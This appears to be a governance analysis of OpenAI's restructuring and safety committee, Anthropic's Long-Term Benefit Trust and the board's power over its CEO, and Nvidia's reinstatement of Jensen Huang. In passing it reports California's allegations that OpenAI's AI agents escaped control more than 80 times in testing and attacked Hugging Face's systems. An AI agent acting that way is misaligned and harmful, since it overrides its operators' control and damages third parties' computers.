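Its complaint that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is less convincing. The Conversation reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax form for 2024. But the agreements bind OpenAI to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no change to that mission since the restructuring. OpenAI still publishes its Charter, in which it promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. That promise would be difficult to enforce because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

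### No sign of the first annual report

The memorandum requires OpenAI to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and such a report could settle some of these questions. Not For Private Gain found that none had appeared by September 2026. There was still no sign of one in early December, more than a month after the restructuring's first anniversary, so there is no official account of the SSC's year.

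OpenAI could argue that its first report is not late, because the memorandum gives no date and does not say which year the report must cover. The memorandum also doesn't require the report to mention the committee. As The Conversation notes, the board of a public benefit corporation decides what to report about the benefits and harms of its business.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee had delayed models, what it knew before the attack on Hugging Face, and how much money and staff it had. It also asked for the contract that gives the committee its approval right. OpenAI would have good reason to leave out details that might help an attacker, but it could publish the number and length of the delays and the committee's budget without much risk.

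### Who can enforce the bargain?

The people OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit cannot vote for its directors, and hardly any could sue. Elon Musk sued as an early donor to enforce the mission. He accused Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit for profit, and asked the court to remove Altman from office. In May 2026 the court dismissed the case because Musk had filed it too late.

The dismissal left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It also shows that private enforcement can be unreliable, since a donor with a sound complaint can lose by suing too late. Musk also runs a competing AI company, so the public could not count on him to want what was best for the mission. Still, without his lawsuit, the public might not know about the SSC's two formal delays.

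The attorneys general are in a stronger position. California can take disputes over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. The attorneys general can also enforce the Foundation directors' duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Proving either would be hard without internal documents, because directors who relied in good faith on a mistaken safety report would have a good defence.

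Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 50 labour, charitable and civic organisations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the restructuring in light of evidence from Musk's trial. The request may have some legal basis, since Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts.

When California Attorney General Bonta announced the deal, he said his office had secured concessions ensuring that safety would be a priority (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). On 16 November 2026 he sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and put growth ahead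 of safety.

Bonta brought the case under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses generally. He may have found it easier to show that OpenAI endangered other people's computers than that its directors neglected a charitable mission. The case could still affect the Foundation, which was supposed to supervise the company and now, as a defendant, has to answer for the company's conduct.

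The possible fines look small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, though it could instead count, for instance, the number of customers misled. The court orders California is seeking matter more than the fines. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

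The lawsuit also raises doubts about the state's access to information. OpenAI had agreed to hold regular meetings and provide timely information about its operations. But the state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is true, the state did not get enough information even when it used subpoenas.

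OpenAI disputes the allegations. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the case.

California has economic reasons to be lenient with OpenAI. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's first commitment in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in the state. Bonta still sued, but only after the incidents became public.

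### What would a share listing change?

OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation's Class N stock would still let it appoint directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up that stock, and the Foundation would have to notify California 21 days before agreeing to weaken its rights. Not For Private Gain nevertheless wants OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the SSC's contract will survive a listing.

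New shares would probably dilute the Foundation's stake, making it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If the stake fell from 26% to 15%, they would need about 78% of the non-Foundation votes instead of 90%. That is still a high threshold, especially with thousands of investors who may not vote.

The Foundation alone chooses OpenAI's directors, so OpenAI could probably opt out of the usual rules on independent directors, as other controlled companies can. The memorandum still requires an independent majority and independent committees, so the attorneys general have given future shareholders a protection that SpaceX's shareholders lack.

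A listing would also make OpenAI disclose more. American companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their main risks, name the directors they consider independent and report significant deals with their own executives and directors. Investors would learn more about contracts like the one with Cerebras. They might also learn more about the SSC, if OpenAI's lawyers decided that the committee's power to stop a product was a risk to revenue.

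A stock market listing would give OpenAI's shareholders another way to sue. Under Delaware law, holders of 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares can go to court to enforce the directors' duty to balance its purpose against profit. Once the company is listed, holders of $2 million worth of shares can do so. Two percent of OpenAI would cost many billions of dollars, so the lower threshold would let far more people sue, including campaigners who could pool their shares. It is less clear that they could enforce the mission-only rule on safety this way, because that rule replaces balancing.

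The financial cost of caution would also become more visible. If the SSC halted a major release and the share price fell by 5%, a Foundation stake of $200 billion would lose $10 billion on paper, ten times what the Foundation pledged to give away in a year. Its directors would have to accept that loss in public. Employees who owned shares would lose money too, and many might blame the committee.

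## Could Anthropic's trust remove the people who run Anthropic?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not a parent nonprofit, is responsible for protecting Anthropic's mission. Its few trustees hold one special share in the company, which lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trust could remove the chief executive, Dario Amodei, only through those four directors, who can outvote the other three and dismiss him. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the trust's directors probably did not have enough votes to do this, because one of the four seats appears to have been empty.

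### One share and five trustees

Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which became the trust in 2023. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the general public has none of the shareholders' rights to elect, remove or sue directors, even though AI may affect the public enormously. Being a public benefit corporation does not give the public those rights, and the trust is supposed to make up for their absence.

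Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a "purpose trust", which serves an aim instead of a list of beneficiaries. Its aim, like the company's, is to combine profit with the mission and the interests of the people Anthropic affects, so the trustees have to balance these and cannot simply put safety first. The company can go to court to enforce the trust's terms, and so can shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

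The trust's share, called Class T, has no claim on profits and can generally vote only on the trust's own directors. It also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain major decisions. The 2023 documents mention only notice, so a trustee who objected to a decision would have had to ask the directors to vote it down. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), however, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions.

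The trust was designed for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Fortune reported in October 2026 that they may not hold the company's stock directly. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees now choose new members. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider whether to keep them. Before making an appointment, they must consult the directors and the chief executive, Amodei, who has no vote on the choice.

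The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to their purpose. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' secrets or avoiding effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Foundation's board settles disputes about what it needs to see.

### Counting the votes for a dismissal

The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei, even if they lose confidence in him. Shortly after OpenAI's crisis in 2023, a company spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove him, the president or any other employee. That decision belongs to the board, so the trustees' influence over it depends on who the board members are.

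Three directors hold trust seats: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the fourth trust seat was still vacant on 7 October. Financial Express's account of insiders' shareholdings at the listing names no new trust director. The other three seats belonged to Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The example assumes that Razavi stayed on after the listing and that these three would oppose a dismissal.

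| Votes to dismiss | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 trust directors, with the fourth seat empty | 3 | A tie, and Amodei stays |
| 3 trust directors, with the fourth opposed | 4 | Amodei stays |
| 4 trust directors | 3 | Amodei goes, if a simple majority is enough |

The trustees would first have to fill the empty seat. In the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks a tied vote, so Amodei could have tried to cast the deciding vote on his own dismissal. A court might have objected, and Anthropic may have changed the rule when it listed. But even without a deciding vote, he would keep his job if the board tied. His supporters could also prevent a vote by staying away, because a Delaware board normally needs a majority of its seats present to do business, and the remaining directors would fill only three of the seven.

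The trust should be able to fill the seat easily, since it needs nobody else's vote. The four trust directors could then hold a valid meeting on their own.

Next, the trustees would have to persuade all four. If one refused, the motion would fail by four votes to three, and the trustees would have to remove that director and elect another. They could do this without other shareholders' support because they hold the only Class T share. But they could not properly appoint someone who had promised to vote for dismissal, because directors owe the company their own judgement. The trustees could only choose someone whose views they already knew, and that person might still change their mind after seeing the evidence.

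The four directors would then vote, but under an earlier version of the charter their four votes might not have been enough. According to loops, that version required some decisions to have the support of either 61% of the directors or the investors' director, and four out of seven is 57%. The list of those decisions was secret. If it included dismissing the chief executive, the trust's directors would have needed Razavi's consent or a fifth vote. The clause had been removed from the charter by October. But *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported in June that certain board decisions still required a supermajority, and a private agreement with investors could contain a similar rule.

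If the vote succeeded, Dario Amodei would lose his job but stay on the board, because the trust did not elect him as a director and cannot remove him. The four could also dismiss Daniela Amodei as president, but she too would keep her seat, so they would have to run the company with both dismissed leaders still on the board.

OpenAI's board had nobody above it who could replace Ilya Sutskever when he changed his mind in 2023. Anthropic's trustees could replace a director who wavered, so the trust is in a stronger position than OpenAI's old board was, provided the trustees don't waver themselves.

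It does nothing about a walkout. Anthropic's employees have a lot of money at stake, and most existing shareholders cannot sell most of their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, according to The Tech Portal. Employees other than founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. A dismissal before those limits ended could cut the value of shares that employees could not yet sell. The company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, so a 10% fall would cost shareholders about $110 billion. The trustees would need strong evidence to justify risking such a loss, and a successor whom the staff would follow.

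The trust's directors can also use their majority in less drastic ways. KSL reports that the board has a safety and risk committee. A board majority can normally decide who sits on its committees, so four directors acting together could fill this one with sceptics, ask for more tests or hold back a model. A committee at OpenAI has twice formally asked for delays without anyone losing a job. However, that committee belongs to the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's directors, while Anthropic's belongs to the company's own board.

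### Founder LLC and the other three seats

The co-founders hold Anthropic's only Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Founder LLC's seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member.

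Founder LLC votes alongside ordinary shareholders to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. It has more than half of the votes, so it can fill all three seats. The Amodeis would need the support of only two of the other five founders to keep their own seats. The founders' share of the vote stays at 50.1% however much stock they sell or give away, so their pledge to give 80% of their personal equity to charity would not reduce it.

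The Class F share carries no vote on the trust's four directors, so the founders cannot use it to remove a director who voted against Amodei. But they might be able to make his dismissal harder in advance. Delaware law lets shareholders amend a company's bylaws, which can require more than a simple majority for board decisions. Unless Anthropic's charter or its agreements with the trust prevent it, Founder LLC could in principle require five votes to dismiss a chief executive. The trust's four directors, though a majority of the board, would then be one vote short. This would look terrible, and the trust might challenge it in court as an attack on its rights.

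A dismissed founder might also keep some power. Founder LLC can remove a member who quits, dies, sells too many shares or is dismissed for "cause", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If the board dismissed Amodei only because it no longer trusted his judgement, he could probably keep voting with the other founders on who should hold his board seat.

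The founders' control eventually ends. The Class F share begins to lapse when two or fewer co-founders, or their successors, remain in Founder LLC. Fortune reports that membership must stay below three for 90 days. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* adds that three founders must keep a minimum number of shares. All seven have stayed since 2021, so a lapse could be decades away, especially if successors can take founders' places.

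Anthropic then plans to stagger its board, which would keep an investor from taking all three of the founders' old seats at one meeting. This could also weaken the trust, because Delaware law by default requires cause to remove a director from a staggered board before their term ends. If Anthropic staggered the trust's seats too and made no exception, the trustees could no longer promptly replace a director only for disagreeing with them about Amodei's successor. Anthropic has strong reason to include an exception, because the trust already has the right to elect and remove its directors.

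### Who could take the trust's power away?

Shareholders may be able to abolish the trust's power even if the trustees object. Morley and colleagues explain that there were three ways to change it in 2023. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also make a change without asking the trustees.

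Anthropic called the supermajority clause a "failsafe" because the trust was an experiment and the company thought it was unlikely to have got everything right the first time. The required supermajority would increase as the trust's power grew, because there would be more experience to draw on and more at stake. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentages when they announced the trust.

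*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, focuses on that omission and objects that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The objection was reasonable, because outsiders could not tell how easily shareholders could use the clause. A clause that needed 95% of all shares would barely limit the trustees' power, while one that a few large investors could trigger over a weekend would leave them with very little.

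Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the trust is workable because of the clause. He told Gioino that trustees who could be removed would back off if investors strongly opposed their plans, so they could push the company in a certain direction but not too far. This reassures investors, but it also means the trustees might back off when they are trying to stop something dangerous that investors want.

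The company's charter seems to protect the trust better than either of them assumed. According to loops, the version in force shortly before the listing gave shareholders no way to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. Any failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

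The listing changed who holds the votes. Fortune reports that the trust's power has no end date, but that power can still be amended. If the 2023 rules still apply, the trustees and directors can no longer change it between themselves, because the trust now has its majority. If the shareholders' failsafe also survived, its effect depends on the percentage required and on whether the founders' Class F vote counts.

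The founders own about 22% of the ordinary Class A shares. Their own shares and the Class F share together give them about 61% of all votes. The table shows what proportion of everyone else's votes would be needed to abolish the trust under two hypothetical thresholds.

| Threshold | Class F counts, founders in favour | Class F counts, founders against | Class F excluded, founders in favour | Class F excluded, founders against |
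|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% | Impossible | 68% | 97% |
| 85% | 61% | Impossible | 81% | Impossible |

In practice, outside investors could not abolish the trust without the founders, because they would need 97% of their own votes and would never agree that widely. The founders might be able to abolish it with about a third of the other votes. Fried's check on the trust would then belong mainly to the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check.

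The trustees would have some protection because their directors could dismiss Amodei at a single meeting, while a listed company needs weeks to organise a shareholder vote. But according to Gioino, a supermajority of shareholders could also remove the directors the trust had appointed. The founders could spend those weeks gathering votes and employees' signatures, and Amodei might return much as Altman did.

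### How the trust has used its power

In late 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. It chose Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Hastings in 2025. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment and said that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board, more than a year before the deadline it had set itself.

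Not all of those directors were easy to identify. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, used company announcements to identify Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, but he was unsure of the fourth. He first guessed Liddell, whose appointment Anthropic had announced in February without mentioning the trust. He later came to think that the company was probably counting its own president, Daniela Amodei, as part of the trust's first majority. By October loops was listing Liddell as a trust director and Amodei as one elected by ordinary shareholders.

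The trust's appointees held a majority for about five weeks. Kreps left the board on 22 May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. For at least four and a half months, including during preparations for the largest share offering ever, the trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board but had appointed only half of the sitting directors. The delay may have been innocent, since good candidates are busy and the trustees may have wanted somebody suited to a listed company. But they would probably have moved faster if they had expected to need a fourth vote soon.

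The trust has been slow to replace its own members too. Of the first five trustees, Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson have also left. Christiano, who was the trust's best-known expert on AI alignment, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, where he helps oversee Anthropic's main competitor. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that a later trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an Anthropic executive.

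The three remaining trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity and is the only original trustee still there; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. If the trust decides by simple majority, two of them could choose most of the board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

Kingston thought these three could judge AI's effects on foreign policy and the economy but had less expertise in loss of control, the danger that AI systems stop obeying people. The trust's directors have a similar gap. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan know how large companies work and could probably recognise when a chief executive was misleading them about money, but they would need help to recognise when one was misleading them about a model. But experienced business leaders may be better at finding a successor and keeping customers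 calm, which OpenAI's old board could not do.

The trustees are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they elect do have one. At the offering price of $83 a share, Narasimhan's 176,050 shares were worth about $14.6 million, and Hastings and Liddell each had stock worth about $780,000. These are small sums for people so wealthy, and far smaller than the founders' stakes of nearly $20 billion each. A charitable fund that Hastings set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares at the listing. These interests don't show that the directors would put the share price above everything else, but the only people in the arrangement without a financial interest are the trustees, who cannot vote on the dismissal.

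### Is stability a good reason to make dismissal hard?

Anthropic's leaders see the obstacles as an advantage. After OpenAI dismissed Altman, worried investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reports that he told them it could not. Amodei was more careful and said that Anthropic's "checks and balances" made such a dismissal much harder.

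Amodei's version has proved more accurate. The trust elected only one director at that time, and it now has the right to elect four. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap even then that she could imagine a repeat of the Altman affair.

But the company has a serious argument that the extra steps make a hasty removal less likely. The trustees have to act through directors who also owe duties to shareholders, and each step gives somebody time to ask for better evidence. OpenAI's directors acted in a hurry, relied heavily on one source and did not hear Altman's side. A trustee with a similar memo would have to convince the other trustees and then four directors, who would probably ask whether anyone had checked it.

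The case for giving the founders a large say is that they know the technology and care about the mission. In its prospectus, Anthropic called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also pointed to profitable opportunities it had passed up, such as building image and video generators, and to its decision to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Weinberg and Pau report the founders' extra votes were meant both to protect them from outside shareholders and to balance the trust.

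A balance of power between the trustees and the founders could be useful. Trustees who choose their own successors might drift away from the mission, and nobody can vote them out. If they filled the board with people who wanted to sell Anthropic to the highest bidder, the founders could use their 50.1% to block the sale. The founders have nearly a veto over any decision that needs shareholders' approval, but not over the chief executive's dismissal, unless they can change the bylaws or abolish the trust.

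The argument depends on the founders remaining the people they say they are. Anthropic's restraint so far is some evidence that they are, although the company chose the examples. A check on management has to work even when management has changed for the worse, and the voting share that would let good founders stop a bad trust would also let them resist a good one if they changed. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that Anthropic told investors that the founders' and the trust's interests might differ from those of other shareholders, and that its model had no direct precedent among public companies.

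Critics also complain that the trust has never used its power against management. There is no public sign that it has removed a director or opposed Amodei on anything important. That alone is weak evidence against the trust, because the trustees may have agreed with how Amodei ran the company or changed his mind in private. But a chief executive who knows how the votes stand has less reason to listen to trustees who are two members short and have left a board seat empty.

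The trustees could deal with much of this themselves by electing a fourth director and two more trustees, at least one of whom can follow a technical argument about a dangerous model. Anthropic could publish the size of the supermajority needed to override the trust and say whether the founders' special share counts towards it. This would help trustees judge how long a dismissal would last, without helping hackers or competitors.

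## How have similar checks fared at other companies?

OpenAI's old board was small, divided and inexperienced, so its defeat in 2023 might be weak evidence about boards in general. In November 2026 the board of a much larger company parted with its chief executive in a more orderly way, but it still took him back 11 days later.

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models. Jensen Huang co-founded it in 1993 and has led it for 33 years. He owns about 3.5% of the company and has no shares with extra votes, according to CNA's *Inside the ‘war room’ that lobbied Donald Trump*. He therefore cannot overrule his directors as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta. Formally, Nvidia's board has as much power over its chief executive as almost any in the industry.

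### Nvidia's 11 days without Jensen Huang

The scandal concerned Huang's private life, a possible foreign intelligence operation and the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, not AI safety. On 8 November Huang told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and the board opened an independent investigation. One of the women, Alice Huang (no relation), had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US authorities were investigating over chip exports. American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and nobody has proved it. The press then reported a second relationship, with an Nvidia executive. The directors accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November, according to Observer, and announced it the next day.

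The directors made the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and appointed the venture investor Harvey Jones as the company's first chair. NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that on 17 November Jones told investors that Huang had resigned after disclosing behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct, and that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". The board had already hired a search firm to find a successor, according to *Nvidia chair dismisses idea of rehiring Huang and vows fast search* (2026). On 22 November the directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, and they announced it the next morning.

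The share price had fallen badly in between. On the day of the announcement Nvidia lost as much as $601 billion in market value, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia market value sinks below US$4 trillion after CEO Jensen Huang resigns*, though it recovered most of that by the close. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO following unanimous vote by company board* puts the fall over his whole absence at 24%, and Mint's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* puts it at roughly 30%. Some of the fall had other causes, as the shares had been sliding since early October because investors were worried about spending on data centres.

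The share price on the day Huang came back gives a cleaner measure of how much investors valued him. It rose by about a third, and CNA reports that the company gained nearly $1 trillion in value. This means the price had been about a quarter lower without him. Even that figure probably exaggerates his value to investors, because they also learned that morning that the US president supported the company.

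Huang's supporters began campaigning within hours of his resignation. An open letter on a website called standwithjensen.com asked the board to reinstate him, let him answer the allegations and explain its concerns in public. Rediff's *Over 1.75 Lakh Signatures, Including Elon Musk, Demand Jensen Huang's Reinstatement* (2026) counted more than 175,000 names by 16 November, including 8,745 listed as current employees, though nobody had verified the signatories' identities. The number of listed employees later reached about 10,000. Nvidia had some 36,000 staff at the start of 2025 and has grown since, so even if every name was genuine, most employees did not sign. The letter also contained no threat by employees to leave.

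President Donald Trump had more influence. At first he suggested that Nvidia hire Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, but he changed his mind as Nvidia's shares fell. Over the weekend of 21 November, he and Vice President JD Vance spoke repeatedly with Huang, the directors and their lawyers, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. The directors asked whether Huang was under investigation and what Trump would say publicly if they reinstated Huang. They were told that Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation and that the government would not regard his return as a problem. Trump later told The Wall Street Journal, in the article that Mint carried, that he had wanted to call the board a week and a half earlier but was not sure he would have been as successful then. He said the falling share price had made the climate better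 for it.

Nvidia gave the board's own reasons in its announcement. It said that after a series of meetings with Huang, the directors were satisfied that he was candid and able to lead, and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident he posed no risk to national security. It also said their investigation would continue.

### Why Nvidia's board gave way

Nvidia's directors failed even though they had avoided several of the mistakes that brought down OpenAI's board. They were unanimous, and Huang had admitted misconduct. His stand-in, Kress, defended the change in public, telling analysts "We've got this" on the day the company reported that its revenue had doubled in a year. No competitor had offered to hire the staff. A loyal deputy and a calmer company might have been enough to save OpenAI's directors.

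Nvidia still had no permanent successor to Huang. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Lacks Clear Successor for Superstar CEO Who Built Company* (2026) had pointed this out ten months earlier. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia faces only more scrutiny after CEO Jensen Huang's bruising week* (2026), Huang has said he does not believe in succession planning, and at one time he had 60 people reporting directly to him. Dan Ye, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins University, told the newspaper that Huang got his job back partly because "nobody can replace him", so in Huang's position he would not groom a successor now either. Michels similarly argued that leaders gain power from being hard to replace.

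Under the dismissal test described earlier, *K*, the cost to shareholders of removing Huang, was something like $1 trillion, and they could watch it grow every day. The harm from keeping him was uncertain, and much of it would fall on American national security rather than on Nvidia, so a board that answers to shareholders had little reason to resist.

Like OpenAI's board, the directors also relied for information on people with a stake in the outcome, since the officials who vouched for Huang wanted him reinstated. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had written a classified memorandum earlier in the year warning of Huang's closeness to Alice Huang, but CBS News reports that neither Rubio nor the director of the CIA took part in the effort to reinstate him. The White House also made clear that its assurances did not cover Alice Huang. Someone who is not under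 criminal investigation can still be a security risk, and the board had not finished its own inquiry into whether Huang was one.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* reports that Lucian Bebchuk, who heads Harvard Law School's corporate governance programme, complained that Nvidia's board had not explained why it now trusted Jensen Huang after he had kept things from it. On 3 December Huang told a Senate committee that he had not disclosed the affair with Alice Huang to the directors.

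The reversal seems to have weakened the board. When it reinstated Huang, it promised to hire a chief compliance officer who would report to a committee of directors. A week later the company said the officer would also report to the chief executive, according to IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* (2026). The article also relays a report that directors had discussed replacing some board members.

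In early December it was uncertain whether Huang would stay. After the Senate hearing, John Busenbark, a business professor at Notre Dame, thought the board would most likely dismiss him, even though this would mean reversing a decision it had made days before. Bill Birmingham of the investment firm Rex Financial expected the directors to do nothing until their investigation reported. Both spoke to Reuters for The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test* (2026). Shareholders, who cheered Huang's return in November, will vote in June 2027 on whether to keep the directors who allowed it.

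### Two founders who did not come back

Travis Kalanick, a founder of the ride-hailing company Uber, was among those who lobbied for Huang. He had lost his own job in June 2017, after months of scandal that included an engineer's account of sexual harassment and an outside law firm's inquiry into the company's culture. Five large investors, led by the venture capital firm Benchmark, sent him a letter demanding that he resign, and he did so within hours.

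The investors were in a weak legal position because Kalanick and his allies held shares with extra votes, and he had the right to fill three seats on the board. Uber had no successor ready and did not appoint an interim chief executive, so a committee of managers ran the company for about ten weeks. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition to bring him back.

After Kalanick resigned, Benchmark sued him in August to take away his right to fill the three seats. The board hired Dara Khosrowshahi, the head of the travel company Expedia, later that month. In September Kalanick used the disputed right to appoint two directors without consulting his colleagues. The board then agreed to abolish the extra votes as part of a large investment by the Japanese group SoftBank. Kalanick sold his shares and left the board at the end of 2019.

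Adam Neumann of the office-rental company WeWork had even more votes, enough to replace his whole board. In September 2019 WeWork had to give up its plan to list because investors refused to buy shares at anything near SoftBank's $47 billion valuation. The company was running out of cash, and SoftBank, its largest backer, wanted Neumann gone but could not outvote him. He stepped down, and the following month he gave up control in return for a package from SoftBank reportedly worth up to $1.7 billion.

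| Chief executive | Who wanted him out | Who wanted him back | What happened to his power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2023 | Four of six directors | Nearly all the staff, Microsoft and other investors | He lost his board seat for four months | Back in five days |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, 2026 | The board | The US president, technology investors, some staff | He regained all his posts | Back in 11 days |
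| Travis Kalanick, Uber, 2017 | Five large investors | More than 1,000 employees | He lost his extra votes | Never returned |
| Adam Neumann, WeWork, 2019 | SoftBank and other investors | Hardly anyone with money | He sold his control | Never returned |

### What made removals last

Legal power is a poor explanation for these results. Kalanick and Neumann lost despite having votes that should have protected them, while Altman and Huang won without such votes. Having a successor ready would surely have helped Nvidia, but Uber forced Kalanick out without one.

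The best predictor of whether a removal lasted is which side the investors took. Uber and WeWork were losing money and needed more from their investors, who had decided that the founder was the problem. Those investors also took away each founder's votes so that he could not regain control. At OpenAI and Nvidia, investors opposed the removal, and the old boards had no time to take a similar step.

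How much the public knew before the removal may have mattered too. Uber's employees had read about its troubles for months before Kalanick left, and WeWork's employees had watched its share offering collapse. OpenAI's staff learned of their board's complaints from one vague sentence. But Nvidia's staff also knew roughly what Huang had done, and many of them cheered when he returned.

In these four cases, both of the removals that lasted had investors' support. Four famous cases cannot prove a rule, and people remember them partly because they were dramatic. But if the pattern holds, the head of an AI company would be hard to remove for being reckless. Investors would support a chief executive who released a dangerous but profitable model, at least until something went wrong. To dismiss him, a board would need backing or leverage from elsewhere, such as staff who agreed with it or a regulator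 who could stop the release anyway.

Large American companies dismiss only about 2% of their chief executives in a year. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), the economist Lucian Taylor modeled how a board decides whether to dismiss its chief executive. In the model, the board gradually learns how able he is from the company's profits, and dismisses him when the expected gain from a replacement exceeds the cost. To reproduce a rate as low as 2%, Taylor had to assume that the average board behaves as if replacing its chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million.

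Most of that sum does not seem to be a real cost to shareholders. Taylor attributed it mainly to entrenchment: directors find dismissal personally unpleasant or are too close to the chief executive. In the model, removing this reluctance and changing nothing else would raise shareholder value by about 3%. So the typical board's *K* is too high because it includes the directors' own discomfort. But at Nvidia, the shareholders themselves think losing Huang would be enormously costly.

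The 2% figure counts only departures that researchers could identify as forced, and companies rarely admit to forcing anyone out. In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021), Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen did not separate forced from voluntary exits. They estimated how many chief executives would have stayed if their companies had done well, and attributed between 38% and 55% of all departures to poor performance. Boards may therefore be more willing to remove chief executives than Taylor's starting figure implies. Huang's exit shows how hard it can be to tell whether a departure was forced, since the company called it voluntary and his supporters' letter said that the board had removed him.

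In both studies, boards act on performance that shows up in the accounts. A chief executive who runs a growing risk of catastrophe may report excellent profits every quarter until the catastrophe happens. Neither study covers how often boards dismiss chief executives for running such risks.

### Ben & Jerry's and guardians who do too much

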